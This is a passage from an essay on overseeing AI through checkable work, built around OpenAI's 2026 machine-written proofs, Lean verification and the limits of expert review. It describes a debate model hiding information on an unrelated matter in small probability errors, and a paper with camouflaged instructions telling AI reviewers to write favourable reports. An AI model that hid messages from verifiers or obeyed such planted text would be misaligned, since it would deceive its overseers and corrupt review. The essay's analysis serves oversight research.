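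Even if all of this holds, the guarantee covers only the verdict. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) points out that a model can often choose which true claims to present, how to frame them and in what order. In the debate protocol the paper analyses, one model reports a long series of probabilities, and small errors in them don't affect who wins. The model can use these errors to convey information about an unrelated matter, and the amount of information can grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

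Holland and colleagues reduce this freedom by also testing for errors that persist across several rounds, which makes more work for the verifier. Their analysis concerns debate, but a person who questions a single model in ordinary language gives it similar choices. She may reach the correct verdict on a plan while the model chooses answers that steer her view of some other question.

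## What AI-written mathematics in 2026 shows

A model that argues in ordinary language can sway readers through its wording, but the program that checks a Lean proof tests only whether each step follows. In 2026 AI companies published hundreds of machine-written proofs, some with a Lean version and some only in prose, and mathematicians had to decide which to believe. Their experience is a rough test of all three premises of the case for checkable work.

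The test had no controls. OpenAI released no matching set of proofs from a model trained to write readably, nobody planted errors to see whether reviewers would catch them, and the company chose which results to publish. Most of the figures on time and computing power also come from OpenAI.

### What OpenAI released

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that the number grows only slightly faster than n. OpenAI shared an AI-generated disproof in May 2026, according to its *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, which presents ten further results from August. The Navier–Stokes proof followed on 8 September as a paper with Lean code.

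On 6 October OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, they form 372 families, each of which can include a main result, its consequences and alternative proofs. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, and the average result took as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

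About 42 percent of the main results have a Lean proof. If each family has one main result, about 156 have a Lean proof and 216 don't. OpenAI planned to add more proofs, but Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) gave the 42 percent figure in October, and Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) still gave it at the end of November.

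OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after the release. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) attributes this to a sign error that invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 others, repairing some proofs and correcting some statements. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI said an internal audit found the problems, but Infobae's November article credits outside experts with finding the error that led to the withdrawals. The 17 manuscripts are about 2.4 percent of the release, but this is a poor estimate of the final error rate because reviewers had barely started.

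OpenAI announced three more results on 26 October. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) describes them as a proof of the Kakeya conjecture, a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, and a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which underpins much of particle physics, exists as a well-defined mathematical object. OpenAI released the first two but withheld the 1,147-page Yang–Mills proof.

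| OpenAI's claim in 2026 | What outsiders received | Who or what has checked it |
|---|---|---|
| Unit-distance disproof, May | The disproof | Mathematicians, who published a paper verifying it |
| Navier–Stokes, September | Paper and Lean code | Lean checked the code, but the code and paper differ |
| 372 families of results, October | 722 manuscripts | Lean for about 42 percent of main results |
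| Exponential Time Hypothesis, October | Proof and Lean code | Lean, with experts still reviewing it |
| Yang–Mills existence, October | No proof | A committee of five physicists has it |

### Hours to produce and hours to check

The Navier–Stokes proof took about 88 hours to produce and 17 hours, about a fifth as long, to formalise and verify, according to OpenAI figures reported in Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. The 17 hours include writing the Lean version. Other people can rerun the check without repeating that step.

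Checking a proof that exists only in prose takes much longer than checking a formalized one. In February OpenAI tried a model on First Proof, a set of ten research problems whose answers their authors had kept private. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledges that correctness "is hard to establish without expert review". Scientific American reported that experts soon questioned several solutions that had at first looked credible, and that proper vetting would take them days.

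Suppose an expert needed two eight-hour days to check each of the 216 October results without a Lean proof. Checking them all would take one person 3,456 hours, or more than a year and a half of full-time work. At three hours each, the model would have produced them in 648 hours, so checking would take about five times as long as producing them.

That comparison leaves out the time the model spent on failed attempts. If it spent three hours on each of the 4,000 problems, it used 12,000 hours, or about 32 for each published family, twice the assumed checking time. But OpenAI can run many copies of a model at once, whereas a given problem may have only a handful of specialists. The number of hours needed from those specialists therefore matters more to an overseer than the ratio of hours.

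Even finding the papers worth checking took time. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London and an expert on Lean, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field. Infobae reports that he considered seven relevant, and only one of those had a Lean proof. *De la pure folie* (2026) reports that some academics spent nearly an hour on the table of contents and abstracts alone. In L'Express' *IA : les mathématiciens déjà débordés*, the physicist Peter Woit expects checking to take many experts months, even if every proof turns out to be right.

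Random spot checks wouldn't reduce the work of checking a proof much, because a single wrong sign can invalidate it. Lean can check every step because the checking is automated.

Mathematicians could ask another model to read the prose. In *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (Information Age, 2026), Melissa Lee of Monash University describes asking OpenAI's public model GPT-5.6 Sol about the release. The model called at least one high-profile result "a serious hallucination". This weaker model may have caught a stronger one's mistake or rejected a correct result. Lee can't tell which from the answer, so she would still need an expert or a Lean proof.

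A model that reads prose can also follow instructions hidden in it. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* describes a biomechanics paper that contained an instruction, in tiny, camouflaged type, for any AI reviewer to write a favourable report. The publisher has retracted the paper. The same trick wouldn't get a false theorem past Lean, which accepts a proof only if every step is valid.

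### Correct but hard to read

The model behind the October release could apparently solve problems that had defeated specialists, but those specialists often found its papers hard to follow. Lee reports that a senior colleague tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems. He told her that if he had received it as a journal editor, "it would have gone straight into the bin". Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the papers AI slop and told Scientific American that he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had sent them. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile was more positive about the papers he saw, but mainly because they cited other people's work better.

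The Navier–Stokes paper had drawn similar complaints. James Maynard, a mathematician at Oxford, told NPR that it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from the proof.

These reports fit the finding by Kirchner and colleagues that training only for correct answers made solutions harder to read. They don't confirm it, because outsiders don't know how OpenAI trained the model, and research mathematics may be hard to follow whoever writes it. The reports do count against the hope that models will write clearly just because they become more capable.

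Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* quotes OpenAI's commitment to improve citations, exposition and presentation in future releases. The commitment doesn't specify a method. OpenAI could train the model, add a second model that rewrites proofs, or pay people to edit them. In October it had people edit the text of at least one paper, about the Riemann zeta function, for readability.

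People also checked the unit-distance result. Mentat's *The redemption proof* (2026) reports that nine mathematicians received the counterexample and that Thomas Bloom, who keeps the main archive of Erdős's problems, put his name to a paper verifying it. Because the problem is about how a number grows as points are added, the mathematicians had to follow an argument covering ever larger arrangements rather than check a single drawing.

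Experts who read closely can also catch what a machine check would miss. One mathematician told Scientific American, for *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, that she and her colleagues had recognised very similar ideas in the literature that the model hadn't credited. But nine people is a lot for one result. At that rate, the 372 families in the October release would need more than 3,300 places on such teams, though many of the results are probably less demanding.

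The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis is more encouraging, since simpler proofs appeared within days. In both cases, others produced the clearer account after the model had finished. This supports separating the solver from the writer, as Kim and Lee did with their translator, but it isn't evidence that the solver can learn to write clearly.

The October papers also cast doubt on the assumption behind checkability training that people will find it easy to check work that a small model can check. A simple program can easily check a Lean proof that people may find very hard to read. Models became much better at satisfying this kind of weak verifier, but their work did not become comparably clear to people, who are weak verifiers too.

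### What exactly did Lean check?

If Lean accepts a proof without gaps or extra axioms, the overseer doesn't need to trust the prover, but she still has to check that the formal statement means what she thinks it does.

Lean will accept a proof that 3 − 5 = 0 if the numbers are natural numbers, because subtraction there stops at zero. A reader who took the minus sign in its ordinary sense would think Lean had certified something false. The statement of a theorem is usually far shorter than its proof, so checking only the statement saves a great deal of reading, but it requires somebody who knows both Lean and the subject.

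A formal statement is easier to check if people fixed the question in advance, as they did with Navier–Stokes, a Millennium Prize problem since 2000. Several mathematicians told Scientific American that they doubted anyone at OpenAI would have thought of some of the October questions, and suggested that the model had posed them itself. If so, an overseer has no original question to compare the formal statements with, and has to decide from scratch whether they are useful.

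An accompanying paper creates a further difficulty. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, compared parts of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper with the Lean code and found that they don't match. They begin with a simple illustration. Let

p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1.

ChatGPT was asked to write a flawed proof in Lean. The theorem, which is true, is that the polynomial p(x) = (x − 1)²(x + 1) is never negative when x is at least −1. The flawed proof factors p(x) as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, although p(0) is 1. ChatGPT used the correct factors instead, and Lean accepted the result as a valid proof of the theorem, but the original proof is still wrong.

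Bastounis and colleagues found two discrepancies of a more technical kind in the Navier–Stokes work:

- One lemma bounds the solution of an auxiliary equation in terms of the function it starts from. To control m derivatives of the solution, the paper uses m + 4 derivatives of that function and the Lean code uses m + 5. The code therefore proves a weaker estimate than the paper claims.
- Another estimate concerns the pressure of the fluid. The code proves a different bound from the paper's and reaches it by a different method.

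A model writes a Lean proof using a paper as a guide, runs the check and revises the proof until it passes. Nothing in this procedure rewards the model for following the paper. If the paper contains a mistake, the model has to depart from it to pass the check.

The researchers don't claim that the Navier–Stokes paper is wrong. Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution to the problem, according to Hindustan Times, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. An overseer who only wants to know whether the theorem is true can therefore ignore the mismatch, but a mathematician who wants to use the paper's m + 4 estimate can't, because Lean has checked only the weaker one.

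Bastounis and colleagues also argue that translating mathematical prose faithfully is, in general, harder than the halting problem, because the translator must resolve ambiguities. That claim covers arbitrary text, but an overseer can refuse ambiguous work and ask for something clearer, just as it can refuse a program that might not halt. Their practical experience is more worrying, since they call the manual comparison "delicate and highly time consuming" and present only two detailed examples.

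The researchers' method resembles Leike's plan for AI assistance. They told GPT-6 Astra that they were worried about a particular lemma. In a little over three minutes, it identified the discrepancy and gave page and line numbers, which they checked by hand. The assistant made the discrepancy much easier to locate, but the researchers had already pointed it to the right lemma, and experts still had to confirm what it found.

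Even if a paper matched its code perfectly, its result might not be new, because Lean also accepts proofs of known theorems. In October 2025 OpenAI claimed that a model had solved ten of Erdős's problems, but Bloom pointed out that it had only found published solutions. Scientific American also reports experts' complaints that two of the most exciting results from August used recent ideas without proper credit.

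The Yang–Mills proof is the clearest case in which AI-written mathematics still has to be taken on trust. The five physicists want to be convinced that the proof is correct before they release it. At ten pages a day, each would need about 23 working weeks to read it once. Caution may be sensible after the withdrawals in October, but until the proof is released, outsiders cannot check it and can only take the word of OpenAI or, later, of the committee.

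### If finding becomes easier

The claimed refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis bears on the argument in another way, because the hypothesis is about how hard it is to find answers. If the claim is correct, OpenAI's algorithm would solve a large enough guest-list puzzle in fewer steps than the hypothesis allows.

The puzzle would have to be enormous for the exponent in the algorithm's running time to be smaller than the number of guests. With logarithms to base 2 and the unknown constant set to 1, as before, that happens only above 65,536 guests, where the two are equal. For a million guests the exponent is about 967,000, and it doesn't fall to half the number of guests until there are 2^256 of them, a number with 78 digits. So the result would overturn a belief about the limits of search, but it wouldn't make large puzzles practical to solve.

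Checking would still take little computation, and P versus NP would remain open. Checking a list for a million guests against four million conditions takes 12 million look-ups, which a computer doing a million per second finishes in 12 seconds.

Some other checks are sound only because cheating requires a hard search. Digital signatures often rely on elliptic curves, where it is easy to multiply a point by a secret number but hard to recover the number from the result. Guan and colleagues mention a further result that, if the refutation stands, would give a way to recover such numbers in less than exponential time. A prover with a fast enough method could forge a signature that the verifier would accept. Faster search can therefore weaken a check that depends on cryptography, but it does not affect the guest-list check.

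### Success, flood, or both

Mathematicians who welcome the releases can note that much of the work appears to be right. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the October results to prove correct or repairable, but also expects some errors, possibly serious. Jared Duker Lichtman of Stanford counts dozens of the results as remarkable, and Michael Douglas of Harvard sees the release as the start of a new era. On this reading, Lean gave mathematicians good reason to accept about 156 of the main results, even though the work came from a model they couldn't inspect and a company many of them distrust.

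Critics say OpenAI left other people to check what it had published. In *Slopocalypse*, Woit complains that the collection was disorganised, that some proofs were wrong, and that the Navier–Stokes mismatch raises doubts about the other Lean-checked papers. Alex Townsend of Cornell thinks OpenAI should have announced the papers with Lean proofs first. According to Exame's *OpenAI divulga 722 manuscritos matemáticos criados por IA ainda não lançada* (2026), an independent advisory group of mathematicians had recommended formal proofs wherever possible and asked companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that researchers can't use.

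Both sides are largely right, because they are mostly describing different papers. When a paper had a Lean proof of a statement people understood, checking took little effort and the prover's motives didn't matter. When it had only a prose proof, a small number of experts still had to check it. The argument for checkable work implies that results should be held back until they pass a check, and Townsend's proposal would have applied that rule. Mathematicians can refuse to believe an unchecked proof, but they couldn't make OpenAI follow the rule.

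The published papers also don't show how often the model is wrong when it claims a proof. It received about 4,000 problems, and OpenAI published 372 families. Sutherland wants the company to publish the failures too. The model's claims would deserve some trust even without Lean if it said it couldn't solve the rest, but much less if it wrote thousands of plausible but false proofs that OpenAI filtered out.

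Mathematics is also an unusually favourable subject for this test. Unlike contracts and safety cases, theorems have exact statements, and a program can check every step of a proof without relying on anyone's judgment. The known errors also look like honest mistakes, such as a wrong sign, so the episode hardly tests whether reviewers could catch a model that was trying to deceive them. Mistakes in mathematics also do little harm. OpenAI could withdraw three papers the next day, but a developer who released a dangerous model relying on a faulty safety argument might not be able to undo the harm.
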